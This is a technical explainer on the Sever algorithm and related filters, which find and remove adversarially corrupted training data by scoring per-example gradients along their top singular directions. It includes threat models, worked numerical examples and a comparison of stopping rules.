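# Sever and related methods: removing poisoned training data by filtering gradients along their top singular directions

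## Corrupted training data and what gradients reveal about it

Sever is an algorithm for training a machine-learning model when an adversary has corrupted a small share of the data. It first fits a model with an ordinary training procedure, called the base learner. It then scores each training example by how strongly it influences that model, discards some of the highest scorers, and runs the base learner again on the rest. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) proved that the remaining error does not grow with the number of parameters, provided the uncorrupted data are not too heavy-tailed.

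Two problems motivated the work. One is that gene-expression datasets contain mislabelled samples and measurement errors, which biologists have had to remove by hand. The other is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds fake records to a training set, for instance by opening fake user accounts. In both cases the bad records tend to resemble one another, and a few of them can do a lot of harm. In their conference slides, Diakonikolas and colleagues described a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, trained on data that was 3% poisoned. An attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang could raise its test error to 30% despite the defences known at the time.

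### The objective and its gradients

Write w for the model's parameters, a vector of d numbers. Each training example i has a loss fᵢ(w), which measures how badly the model with parameters w does on that example. In linear regression, with features xᵢ and response yᵢ, the loss is ½(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Training means looking for a w that makes the average loss small:

F(w) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(w).

This average, F, is a proxy for the clean objective, which is the expected loss over the distribution the honest data came from. The goal is to minimize the clean objective, but when some examples are corrupt, its minimum can be far from that of F.

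The per-example gradient ∇fᵢ(w) is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction that increases the loss on example i fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase. For linear regression, it is xᵢ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ), the features multiplied by the prediction error. Gradient descent moves w a small step against the average of these vectors, so each example's gradient directly measures its influence on that step. An example with unusual features has no influence if the model predicts it exactly, because its gradient is zero.

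A stationary point of F is a point where the average gradient is zero. Training usually stops slightly short of one, so the theory works with approximate stationary points. Diakonikolas and colleagues call a point γ-approximate if no movement permitted by the constraints on w lowers the objective at a rate faster than γ. Without constraints, this means the gradient has length at most γ. If the objective is convex (bowl-shaped), a stationary point is a global minimum. For a neural network it may be worse than a global minimum, and a guarantee about gradients only ensures that the point is approximately stationary.

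The centred gradient matrix is the n × d matrix whose rows are the n per-example gradients at some fixed w, each with the average gradient subtracted. The variance of the gradients along a unit vector v is the average squared projection of these rows onto v, which equals vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients. The variance is largest along the top eigenvector of Σ, which is also the top right singular vector of the centred gradient matrix. Standard numerical libraries can compute this vector quickly, even for large d.

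### What the adversary may do

Sever's theory assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power. First, n clean examples come from the true distribution. The adversary then looks at all of them and replaces any εn with whatever it likes, where ε is the contamination fraction. The algorithm receives the resulting n examples with no indication of which were replaced. Statisticians call this strong contamination, and it is closely related to nasty noise in learning theory.

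In Peter Huber's milder 1964 model, the adversary picks a noise distribution N without seeing the sample, and the data come from the mixture (1 − ε)X + εN, where X is the true distribution. This adversary can only add bad points. Replacement is harder to defend against because the adversary also deletes points, which can bias the clean examples that remain. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) points out that an adversary can choose its deletions to mask the bias that its planted points introduce. For example, someone who wants a spam filter to pass a certain phrase could plant harmless mail containing the phrase and also remove the genuine spam that contains it.

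Several models fall between these two. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that in malicious noise the examples the adversary can corrupt are chosen at random, whereas in nasty noise the adversary chooses them. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) describes an oblivious adversary that can coordinate its bad points but must commit to them before the clean sample is drawn.

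Seeing the data gives an adversary little advantage, at least if data are plentiful. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any algorithm that withstands a blind adversary can be made to withstand the sighted version of the same adversary by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on a random subset of it. The larger sample need only be polynomial in the original size, though their general bound is a steep fourth power. Some increase is unavoidable. Suppose the data are uniform over an unknown subset of m possible values and the task is to estimate the size of that subset. About √m samples are enough against a blind adversary that deletes points, but close to m are needed against a sighted one. The equivalence holds only within a type of corruption, so it does not show that an adversary that can only add points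 is equivalent to one that can replace them.

Sever's theorems cover the case where bad points replace clean ones, but in their experiments Diakonikolas and colleagues only added bad points to a clean dataset, which is essentially Huber's setting.

Under any of these models, more data eventually stops helping. If two distributions differ only on an ε share of their mass, the adversary can make samples from one look like samples from the other, even though their means may differ. As a result, when the data's variance is at most σ² in every direction, the smallest error a defence can hope for in estimating the mean is on the order of σ√ε, however large the sample (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*).

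### Harmful outliers are large and aligned

Now suppose that the base learner has finished on corrupted data and has reached a stationary point of F. The average of all the gradients there is zero. Let g be the average gradient of the surviving clean points and b the average gradient of the outliers. Then

(1 − ε)g + εb = 0, so b = −((1 − ε)/ε) g.

If the outliers have done no damage, g is close to zero. If they have shifted the model to bad parameters, g has some appreciable length δ, and the outliers' gradients must cancel it to keep the model there. Because there are few outliers, their average gradient must be much longer than g. At ε = 1%, it must be 99 times as long and point in exactly the opposite direction. Outliers with long but scattered gradients would mostly cancel one another, and outliers with short gradients could not offset g even if those gradients all pointed the same way.

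Outlier gradients that are both long and aligned increase the variance in the direction they share. Along the direction of b, a fraction ε of the points are outliers at an average distance of about δ/ε, so they add at least about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. Diakonikolas and Kane give this calculation for the mean of a set of points, and it applies unchanged to gradients. With ε at 1% and δ equal to σ, the outliers add 100σ² in a direction where the clean points contribute at most σ². An excess of that size will show up in the top singular direction of the centred gradient matrix. A displacement will go undetected if it is so small that δ²/ε is comparable to σ², which happens when δ is around σ√ε, the same order as the unavoidable floor.

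Serious damage implies excess variance in some direction, but such variance can also occur without damage, and the direction where it is largest need not be the direction of the damage. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, describe how an adversary can exploit this. Two bad points placed far out on opposite sides of the mean greatly increase the variance along the line between them without moving the mean. Other bad points can meanwhile shift the mean in a perpendicular direction. A method that examines only one direction at a time therefore has to run repeatedly, removing the largest anomaly each time so that it can detect the next.

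A defence can therefore leave some outliers in the data. Diakonikolas and Kane call the ones that shift the estimate appreciably "consequential outliers". If an adversary scatters its points in random directions at the same distance as the clean points, they may be impossible to tell apart from the clean points, but they hardly affect the estimate.

### Why removing long gradients fails

If harmful gradients must be large, deleting the largest gradients is a sensible defense in one dimension, but it fails in many dimensions because gradients from clean data are also large.

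Suppose the clean gradients have variance σ² in each of d perpendicular directions. The squared length of a centred gradient is the sum of d squared coordinates, each about σ² on average, so a typical length is about σ√d. If the gradients are Gaussian, their lengths cluster tightly around that value. A length cut-off that keeps the clean points must be at least σ√d, so an adversary can add poisoned gradients of that length without having them removed. If these make up a fraction ε of the data and all point the same way, they shift the average gradient by about εσ√d.

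Suppose a model has d = 10,000 parameters and n = 100,000 training examples, and an adversary controls ε = 1% of the examples, which gives 1,000 outliers. A typical clean gradient has length 100σ. If the outlier gradients have the same length, sorting by length can't separate them from the clean ones. They would move the average by roughly 0.03σ if they pointed in random directions, but they move it by a full σ when they all point the same way, which is ten times the floor of σ√ε. However, their projections onto that shared direction lie about 100 standard deviations from the bulk of the clean projections, which are mostly of size σ, so the outliers raise the variance in that direction about a hundredfold.

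The shift εσ√d stays on the order of σ only if ε is at most about 1/√d, which Diakonikolas and colleagues give as the limit of naive outlier removal. One of the datasets they test on, a collection of Enron emails, has 5,116 dimensions, so the limit is about 1.4%. For a model with a billion parameters, it would be about three examples in 100,000. These figures assume that the clean gradients spread equally in all directions. If most of the variance is in a few directions, clean gradients are shorter than σ√d, so a length test works better.

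Other simple remedies have the same factor of √d in their error. Taking the median of each coordinate separately allows an error of order ε in every coordinate (in units of σ), and over d coordinates these errors combine to ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, is no better in the worst case. The Tukey median, which in effect requires a good estimate in every direction at once, achieves an error independent of d for Gaussian data, but computing it is NP-hard in general. Discarding the examples with the highest loss fails because the corrupted model has already shifted towards the outliers, which often have lower loss than the real data.

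### From estimating means to training models

The spectral method grew out of a simpler problem, estimating the mean of a set of points when a fraction ε of them is corrupt. Klivans, Long and Servedio had used a spectral test in 2009 to discard outliers when learning linear classifiers, with an error that grew logarithmically with the dimension d. In 2016 two groups independently found efficient methods for estimating means and covariances. Lai and colleagues alternated outlier removal with projection onto the half of the directions that had the most variance, and their error grew only as √(log d). Diakonikolas and colleagues removed the dependence on d for Gaussian data. One of their two algorithms, the filter, computes the direction of greatest variance, removes points that lie far along it if the variance there is too high, and repeats.

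When the same group implemented the 2016 filter as written, it removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too cautious. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) tuned the thresholds to the data and reduced the number of samples that the proof required. They also showed that the clean data need not be Gaussian. If the clean points have variance at most σ² in every direction, the filter recovers the mean to within a constant multiple of σ√ε. They tested the filter on a well-known genetic dataset whose top two principal components reproduce a map of Europe. A small number of planted samples ruined the map, and the filter restored it.

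At any fixed w, the gradient of the clean objective is the mean of the clean per-example gradients, so estimating it from corrupted data is a robust mean estimation problem. Sever, posted in March 2018 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019, applies the filter only after the base learner has converged. At about the same time, Prasad and co-authors proposed solving the estimation problem afresh at every step of gradient descent. Earlier robust methods mostly dealt with one statistical task each. The exception was a general-purpose algorithm that Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant published in 2017, but it had to solve a large semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation that scales badly, and it lost considerable accuracy even on clean data. Sever adds only the computation of one singular vector per round to ordinary training.

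## The loop: fit, centre, project, remove, refit

Sever keeps a working set S of training examples, which at the start contains all n of them. Each round either shrinks S or ends the loop. The user supplies the loss functions f₁, …, fₙ, a base learner, and a number σ that bounds the spread of the clean gradients. The contamination fraction ε is not an input. Diakonikolas and colleagues call the procedure Algorithm 1, and one round of it goes as follows:

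1. Run the base learner on the examples in S to get parameters w.
2. Compute the gradient ∇fᵢ(w) of every example in S, and the average ĝ of these gradients.
3. Subtract ĝ from each gradient to form the centred gradient matrix G, with one row for each example in S.
4. Find v, the top right singular vector of G.
5. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((∇fᵢ(w) − ĝ)·v)².
6. Pass S, the scores and σ to the filter, which returns either S itself or a smaller set.
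7. If the set has shrunk, go back to step 1 with the smaller set. Otherwise return w.

### What each step is for

Step 1 treats the base learner as a black box. Given any loss functions that are bounded below, the learner must return an approximate stationary point of their average. Gradient descent usually finds one, and some models have a direct formula. The requirement covers any loss functions because S may contain outliers whose losses are much steeper than those of the clean data. These outliers can make gradient descent slow on the corrupted objective even if it would be fast on the clean one. Least squares avoids this problem because its minimum can be computed directly, and the equations are no harder to solve when an example has features far from the mean and therefore a very steep loss.

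The rest of the round relies on the average gradient being close to zero at w. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (Rohatgi and Syrgkanis, 2021) adapts Sever to a setting where the base learner can't ensure this. In instrumental-variables regression, a method economists use to estimate causal effects, the vectors that should average to zero are not the gradients of any loss. The paper's procedure minimizes the squared length of their average, but on corrupted data it can get stuck at a point where the average is still large, so a second filter is needed that uses the derivatives of those vectors to detect such cases.

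The centring in steps 2 and 3 changes nothing if the base learner reaches an exact stationary point, because the average gradient there is zero. But if the user restricts w to a bounded region, the fit can end on the boundary, where the average gradient may be large. Every row of an uncentred matrix would then share that component, and the top singular vector might point along it. Centring also matters in classification when each class is filtered separately, because the average gradient over a single class is generally not zero even when the average over all the data is. Diakonikolas and colleagues centred and filtered each class separately because this improved their results.

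Step 4 reduces each gradient from d numbers to one. A standard method finds the top singular direction without forming the d × d covariance matrix. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by G and then by the transpose of G, and repeats until the vector's direction settles. Each repetition takes about 2|S|d multiplications.

*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) compares using one singular direction with using several on a related task, where centred gradients are used to pick out images of an unfamiliar kind from a mixed, unlabelled collection. Scoring with the top singular vector alone worked better than averaging the scores from several. The test used one pair of image datasets and no adversary, so it is weak evidence about poisoned data, where the outliers may lie in several directions.

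Step 5 squares the projection because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the score has to treat both sides of the average alike. Squaring also makes the average score equal to the variance of the gradients along v. Since v is the direction of largest variance, a small average score means the variance is small in every direction.

The filter in step 6 uses this. If the average score is below a constant multiple of σ², it returns S unchanged. Otherwise it draws a threshold T uniformly at random between zero and the highest score, and keeps only the examples that score below T (other removal rules are possible). An example's chance of removal is therefore its score divided by the highest score. Anyone implementing the filter from the paper will find that the printed pseudocode instead compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ, but the proof uses the average score and σ²,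 and Rohatgi and Syrgkanis also write the test with the average.

When the loop ends, the base learner has made the average gradient over S small, and the filter has found no excess variance. If earlier rounds have not removed too many clean points, the lack of excess variance implies that this average is close to the average gradient over the clean points. The clean average is then also small, so w is an approximate stationary point of the clean objective.

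### The steps for least squares

For linear regression with squared loss, a round consists of explicit formulas. The base learner solves

Σ xᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

for ŵ, with the sum running over S. Write rᵢ = ŵ·xᵢ − yᵢ for the prediction error on example i. Its gradient is rᵢxᵢ, and the corresponding row of G is

Gᵢ = rᵢxᵢ − (1/|S|) Σ rⱼxⱼ.

The second term is zero, because ŵ solves the first equation. The outlier score is therefore

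τᵢ = (Gᵢ·v)² = rᵢ²(xᵢ·v)².

An example scores highly if the model predicts it badly and its features extend far along v, but a large value of one can make up for a small value of the other. An error of 0.1 on an example whose features reach 50 units along v gives a score of 25, as does an error of 5 on an example whose features reach one unit. After the filter removes some examples, the base learner solves the first equation again over the rest, and every error rᵢ changes.

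In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large parameters. The penalty adds the same vector to every example's gradient, so centring removes it, and G is the same whether or not the individual losses include the penalty.

### A worked example

The loop is easiest to follow with the loss fᵢ(w) = ½‖w − xᵢ‖², where xᵢ is a data point. Its gradient is w − xᵢ, and the average gradient is zero exactly when w is the mean of the data, so fitting the model means computing that mean.

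In this example, 9,000 clean points in d = 400 dimensions have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, so σ = 1. An adversary adds 1,000 outliers, all at the same point, 12 units from the origin along the first axis, which makes the contamination fraction 10%. The base learner returns the mean of all 10,000 points, which lies at (1,000 × 12)/10,000 = 1.2 on the first axis. The true mean is 0, so the fit is off by 1.2.

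Each outlier is 12 − 1.2 = 10.8 from the fitted mean. A clean point's squared distance from that mean averages 401.44, with 1 + 1.2² = 2.44 from the first axis and 399 from the others, so its distance is about 20. The outliers are much closer to the fitted mean than the clean points and have lower loss.

| | Clean points, typical value | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the centred gradient | 20.0 | 10.8 |
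| Loss | 200.7 | 58.3 |
| Outlier score along the first axis | 2.44 | 116.64 |
| Chance of removal | 2.1% | 100% |

Assuming Gaussian data, a filter that removed the 1,000 points with the longest gradients would remove only clean points. The error would rise from 1.2 to about 1.3 because outliers would make up a larger share of the remaining data. A filter that removed the points with the highest losses would remove the same ones, since the loss here is half the squared length of the gradient.

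Sever uses the variance in each direction instead. Along the first axis, the variance is 0.9 × 2.44 + 0.1 × 116.64 = 13.86. Along every other axis it is 0.9, because the outliers are all at zero there. In a finite sample, chance raises the variance in some directions, but only to about 1.3 with 9,000 Gaussian points. The top singular direction is therefore very nearly the first axis, and along it every outlier has a score of 10.8² = 116.64.

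Suppose no clean point scores above the outliers' 116.64. The filter draws T between 0 and 116.64, so it always removes all 1,000 outliers. It removes a clean point with probability τᵢ/116.64. Clean scores average 2.44, so this probability averages 2.44/116.64 = 2.1%, and the filter removes about 188 of the 9,000 clean points on average.

More of those 188 points come from the side away from the outliers, where clean points tend to score higher because the scores measure distance from 1.2 rather than from 0. If the clean data are symmetric, the lost points average about −0.98 on the first axis, and the remaining 8,812 average 188 × 0.98/8,812, or about 0.02. This average is the new fit, with about one-sixtieth of the original error.

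These figures assume an average number of removals, but a single draw of T can give quite different results. With Gaussian data the highest clean score is around 25, so in nearly four draws out of five the filter removes all the outliers and no clean points. The average of 188 comes from the remaining draws. About 3% of the time T is below 4, and then the filter removes more than a fifth of the clean points and the new fit is off by more than 0.36.

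Usually, the variance in the second round is at most about 1.5 in every direction, so the filter removes no points and Sever returns the second fit.

The outcome of this example depends on the filter's variance limit. Sever's proof uses 12σ², just below 13.86. Rohatgi and Syrgkanis use 24 times the variance bound, and with that limit the loop would have stopped in the first round and returned a fit that was off by 1.2. This would not contradict the theory, which only guarantees an error within some constant multiple of σ√ε (0.32 here).

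### Why one round may not be enough

The scores depend on the gradients at the current w. Removing some outliers and rerunning the base learner changes w, so an example that looked harmless before may now have a large gradient.

This effect is strongest with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), which support vector machines use to separate examples labelled y = +1 from those labelled y = −1. If the model classifies an example correctly with a margin, y(w·x), greater than 1, the loss is flat and the gradient is zero. Otherwise the gradient is −yx, even if the margin is only slightly below 1.

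Suppose one group of outliers has pulled a two-parameter model to w = (1, 0.5), and the data also contain an outlier with features x = (−1, 6) and label +1. Then w·x = 2, so this outlier has zero gradient, and the filter has almost no chance of removing it. If the filter removes the first group and the new fit is w = (1, 0), then w·x = −1 and the model misclassifies the remaining outlier. Its gradient becomes (1, −6), with a length of about 6.1, so the filter can detect it in the next round. Diakonikolas and colleagues saw the same effect in their spam experiments, where a few attacks required a third round.

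An outlier with zero gradient does no harm at the current w, so Sever can safely stop while such outliers remain in S. After removing the high scorers and refitting, Sever needs to check the gradients again before returning the result, because the remaining outliers might have distorted the new fit.

With squared loss the effect is milder, because the gradient is zero only when the prediction is perfect. But a model that mostly fits a group of outliers will still have small errors on them, so they will get low scores.

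Further rounds are also necessary if the outliers lie in more than one direction. In the example of the mean, suppose the adversary puts 600 outliers 18 units out on the first axis and 400 the same distance out on the second. The top singular direction is then close to the first axis, tilted by about 7 degrees. Outliers in the first group score about 285 each and those in the second only about 11, so the filter is certain to remove the first group but has only about a 4% chance of removing the second. If it keeps the second group, the next round has 9,000 clean points and 400 outliers, and the variance is largest along the second axis, at about 14.2. All 400 outliers now have the highest score, so the filter removes them.

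Sever also recomputes the average gradient in every round, using only the examples currently in S. Scores measured from an old average would include the squared distance between the old average and the new one. In the first version of the example, the remaining clean points have a variance of about 1 along the first axis, but their average squared distance from the old mean of 1.2 is about 2.4. The filter might then remove clean points to correct an excess that comes only from the outdated centre. This problem does not arise when the base learner reaches an exact stationary point, because refitting then brings the average gradient back to zero.

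### How many rounds the loop takes

The loop always ends. T is never higher than the highest score, and the filter keeps only examples that score below T, so whenever it removes anything, it removes the highest-scoring example. Every round except the last removes at least one example from S, so there can be at most n rounds.

Training a model n times would be impractical for a large dataset, but the filter usually needs far fewer rounds than this bound allows, because the random threshold usually removes many examples at once. Diakonikolas and Kane report that on real datasets with planted outliers, the randomized filter typically finishes in a small constant number of iterations. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance at between two and four.

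Some particular problems have better guarantees. For linear regression, *Robust Regression Revisited* (Jambulapati, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm of the same type that calls the base learner 1/ε times, up to logarithmic factors. When the contamination fraction ε is 1%, that is on the order of a hundred fits. Apart from the logarithmic factors, the number of fits does not depend on the size of the dataset.

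The n-round bound only guarantees that the loop stops. An unlucky series of thresholds could remove so many clean points that the final fit is useless. To guard against this, Rohatgi and Syrgkanis discard the result if their version of the loop has removed more than a fraction 11ε of the data, then start again from the full dataset with new random thresholds. Each run fails with probability at most one in ten, so the chance that three runs all fail is at most one in a thousand. The check can never trigger once ε exceeds about 9%, because 11ε is then more than the whole dataset.

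## Deciding which points to remove

Outlier scores rank the examples, but a filter also needs a rule for how many to remove and when to stop. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved their theorem for one rule and ran their experiments with another. Later filters lower the weights of suspicious examples instead of deleting them. In practice, these rules differ mainly in what the user has to know in advance.

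### A random threshold

Sever's theorem covers the filter described earlier, which draws a random threshold T and deletes the examples above it unless

(1/|S|) Σ τᵢ ≤ cσ²,

where the proof takes c = 12. The square on σ, missing from the printed pseudocode and from one line of the proof, is necessary because doubling every loss multiplies the scores by four and σ only by two. Using the sum of the scores, as the pseudocode does, causes more damage in practice. The scores of 10,000 clean points with variance 1 add up to about 10,000, so a filter with a limit of 12 would go on removing clean points until almost none were left.

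An example's chance of removal is proportional to its score, so the expected number of points removed from a group is proportional to the group's total score. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the 1,000 outliers have a total score of 116,640 and the 9,000 clean points a total of about 21,960, so the filter removes on average more than five outliers for each clean point. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the filter removes, in expectation, at least as many outliers as clean points whenever the average score is above the limit and at least two-thirds of the data remain. Below the limit, ordinary variation among the clean points may account for most of the total score, so removing more points could do more harm than good.

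The user has to supply σ, the spread of the clean gradients, without knowing which gradients are clean. If σ is too small, clean data can fail the test, and the filter keeps deleting clean points. The constant 12 leaves some room for this error: in the example, clean data would still pass with a σ about three times too small. There is much less room for a σ that is too large. Supplying 1.1 instead of 1 would raise the limit to 14.5, above the variance of 13.86, and Sever would return the corrupted fit. In general, the displacement that can go undetected grows in proportion to the supplied σ.

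### A fixed share

For their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues dropped the random threshold and the stopping test. In each of r rounds, they removed the fraction p of examples with the highest scores and refitted the model. They report that this simpler version worked well in practice, and their published code includes it as filterSimple.

This rule doesn't need σ, but choosing p and r sensibly requires an estimate of the contamination fraction ε. In the regression experiments, p was ε/2 and r was 4, so the filter removed about twice as many examples as there were outliers. The researchers knew ε because they had planted the outliers, but someone who suspects their dataset is poisoned usually doesn't know it.

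For classification they set

p = (n₊ + n₋)/min(n₊, n₋) × ε/r,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples, and removed that share from each class separately. The first factor allows for an attacker who puts all the outliers in the smaller class. Suppose that class holds a quarter of the data, ε is 1% and r is 2. The outliers could then make up about 4% of the smaller class, and the formula removes 2% of each class per round. The price is that the filter deletes about 4% of the whole dataset to get rid of 1%.

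In the example of the mean, with 500 points removed per round, the rule deletes all 1,000 outliers in the first two rounds. The third and fourth rounds then delete 1,000 clean points, a ninth of the clean data. If the user had guessed that ε was 4% instead of 10%, and so removed 200 points per round, 200 outliers would remain after all four rounds and shift the mean by 0.26. Running only one round of 500 would leave 500 outliers and shift the mean by 0.63. The rule cannot detect any of these mistakes because it never checks the remaining variance.

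### Lowering weights

Soft removal avoids the risk of an unluckily low threshold by giving every example a weight cᵢ, initially 1, and updating it in each round:

cᵢ ← cᵢ(1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ),

where τₘₐₓ is the highest score. An example loses exactly the share of its weight that equals its chance of deletion under the random threshold. The mean and the covariance are then weighted averages, and in a loop like Sever's the base learner would have to minimize a weighted loss. In the example of the mean, one update reduces the weight of every outlier to zero and takes an average of 2.1% from the clean points. The new mean is off by about 0.02 every time.

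Soft removal still needs a stopping rule. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) describes a version that compares the largest variance with a multiple of a supplied bound, so it depends on σ just as the random threshold does. (The printed comparison is the wrong way round and would end the loop when the variance is large.)

*Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a filter by Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia that uses ε instead. The weights start at 1/n, so they add up to 1. In each round, the filter finds the highest cut-off at which the examples scoring at or above it have a total weight of at least ε. It sets all lower scores to zero, which protects most of the data, and then applies the update. The loop ends when the total weight falls below 1 − 2ε.

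If ε is too small, this filter can stop before it has removed all the outliers. In the earlier example, 600 outliers lie 18 units out on one axis and 400 lie equally far out on another. If the user sets ε to 2%, the first update removes the group of 600 and leaves a total weight of 0.94. This is below 1 − 2ε = 0.96, so the filter stops, and the other 400 outliers shift the mean by 0.77. With the correct value of 10%, the filter continues until the total weight is below 0.8, so it also removes weight from clean points after the last outlier has gone.

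### Doing without σ

A filter can work without σ by keeping its best result so far. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) develops one such filter, the covariance-agnostic filter, for distributed training, where many computers each send a server a vector computed from their gradients. It needs only an upper limit f, below n/2, on how many of the n vectors are corrupt.

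The filter repeats the soft update. In each round, it computes the weighted mean and the largest variance in any direction, and records the mean if that variance is the lowest so far. Once the total weight is below n − 2f, it returns the recorded mean.

For any n − f of the vectors, and so for the clean ones in particular, the squared distance between the filter's output and their mean is at most κ times their largest variance, where

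κ = (6f/(n − f)) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))².

The distance is therefore at most 0.92σ when 10% of the vectors are corrupt, and at most 0.25σ when 1% are. Here σ² is the actual largest variance of the clean vectors, which the filter does not need as an input. κ does not depend on the number of dimensions, d. Allouah and colleagues note that the corresponding bound for standard alternatives, such as the coordinate-wise median, uses the total variance over all directions, which can be d times as large as σ².

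The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, with 10% corruption, the largest variance stays above about 2.8 times the clean variance in every round. The updates then take at least as much weight from the corrupt vectors as from the clean ones. The corrupt vectors can lose at most f units of weight, so the total never falls below n − 2f and the loop never ends. But each update reduces at least one weight to zero, so the loop must end within about 2f rounds. The largest variance must therefore have been at or below the limit in some round, and the recorded mean comes from a round where the variance was at least as low.

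This argument fails if f is smaller than the actual number of corrupt vectors. Setting f too high is safer but wastes data, because trimming the tails of clean data also lowers the variance. The lowest variance may then occur in a late round, after the clean vectors have lost a lot of weight.

Sever's gradients change whenever the base learner runs again, unlike the vectors here, which stay fixed while the weights change. A version of Sever without σ would therefore have to record the fitted parameters from the round with the lowest variance. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) uses the filter inside gradient descent and faster methods and obtains errors that do not depend on the dimension. RandEigen, the filter in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), also checks whether the largest variance has settled.

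The rules differ in what they cost when the data contain no outliers at all:

| Rule | User supplies | Loop ends when | Clean data lost if there are no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random threshold | σ | average score is at most cσ² | none, if σ is right |
| Fixed share | p and r | r rounds are over | about rp |
| Soft removal, variance test | σ | largest variance is below a multiple of σ² | none, if σ is right |
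| Soft removal, weight limit | ε | total weight is below 1 − 2ε | more than 2ε |
| Covariance-agnostic filter | f | total weight is below n − 2f | at most 2f/n |

### Scoring along several directions

All these rules can use scores from more than one direction. If v₁, …, vₖ are the top k singular vectors of the centred gradient matrix, the score becomes

τᵢ = Σⱼ ((∇fᵢ(w) − ĝ)·vⱼ)²,

with the sum running from j = 1 to k. With k = 1 this is Sever's score, and with k = d it is the squared length of the centred gradient.

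A second direction helps when the outliers form two groups. In the example with 600 outliers on one axis and 400 on the other, the top direction alone gives the smaller group a score of only about 11. With k = 2, the two groups score about 287 and 300, while clean points average less than 4, so a single round is likely to remove both groups.

Each extra direction also adds ordinary variation to the scores of clean points. In the example with all 1,000 outliers at one point, the outliers gain almost nothing from further directions, but a clean point gains about 1 from each. By about 100 directions the average clean point scores as high as an outlier, and with all 400 it scores far higher. The limit in the stopping test also has to rise, from cσ² to about ckσ², so a moderate excess in one direction is easier to miss.

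Another reason to use several directions is that clean gradients may vary much more in some directions than in others. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that real data often have a few large singular values and many small ones, and that Sever should handle this case better. The top direction may then reflect a real difference between groups of clean examples, and the outliers may only show up in the third or fourth. Adding those directions makes the outliers count towards the score, but the large clean variation still counts too. The evidence on how many directions to use is mixed. One direction did better than several in the image test described earlier, while a study of poisoned code models used ten.

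### The cost of finding the direction

Power iteration, the repeated multiplication that finds the top direction, takes much less computation than building the covariance matrix. Allouah and colleagues report that their filter takes on the order of f(nd² + d³) operations if it builds the matrix, and fnd log d with power iteration. The direction need not be exact. If two directions have almost the same variance, power iteration takes a long time to separate them, but either one is good enough for detecting excess variance.

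Memory is usually a tighter limit than computation. The network in Allouah and colleagues' experiments is small, with 431,080 parameters. Even so, a filter that scored each of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, would have to store about 26 billion numbers, or 103 gigabytes at four bytes each. One pass over them takes about 52 billion multiplications, which is little work for a modern graphics processor. Building the covariance matrix would take about 200,000 times as many, and the matrix alone would fill about 740 gigabytes. Allouah and colleagues avoided the problem because they filtered one vector per computer and had at most 100 computers.

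A program can save memory by recomputing the gradients in small batches and discarding each batch after use, but it must then go through the whole dataset on every pass. Linear models don't need this recomputation because the gradient of example i is a single number multiplied by its features xᵢ. The program can therefore compute every projection from the original data and one extra number per example.

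### Loss and gradient length

A filter that scores examples by their loss needs only one number per example and no singular vectors. Gradient length is also simpler to compute than a shared direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested both as baselines in the same loop as Sever, changing only the score, and Sever was more reliable for the reasons given earlier.

Loss is more informative when a good model can fit every clean example almost perfectly. Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026), in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse a method for this situation. At each step it draws a random batch of examples, computes their losses, and keeps the fraction q with the lowest losses. It then takes a gradient step on one of these, chosen at random. Rejected examples can still be used in later steps. Setting q to 1 gives ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

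Their corruption model lets an unknown, fixed set of examples have misleading losses and gradients, with no assumption about how the errors arose. The restrictions on the clean examples are much stronger than Sever's. Each clean loss must be convex, and both the loss and its gradient must be zero at the solution. The outliers' losses must be non-negative, and no example's gradient can change too abruptly as the parameters change.

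These conditions limit the harm from an outlier that gets through. A non-negative loss whose gradient cannot change abruptly has a small gradient wherever its value is small. As the model approaches the solution, the clean losses shrink, which lowers the cut-off, so any outlier that still passes can move the model only a little. The method therefore converges to the clean solution, with no remaining error of order σ√ε. This is consistent with the limit on robust estimation, because the clean gradients are all zero at the solution and so have no variance.

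The main guarantee also requires large batches. The accepted and rejected parts of a batch must each be larger than the number of outliers in the entire dataset. With 100,000 examples and 1% contamination, that means computing more than 2,000 losses for each step on a single example. Haddock and colleagues prove a weaker result for smaller batches, in which the speed of convergence depends on the chance of picking an outlier. In their experiments, always taking the example with the lowest loss often stalled because the model already fitted that example. Intermediate values of q often did better, and the best value was frequently close to the share of clean data, so in practice this filter also benefits from a good estimate of ε.

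## What the clean gradients must satisfy

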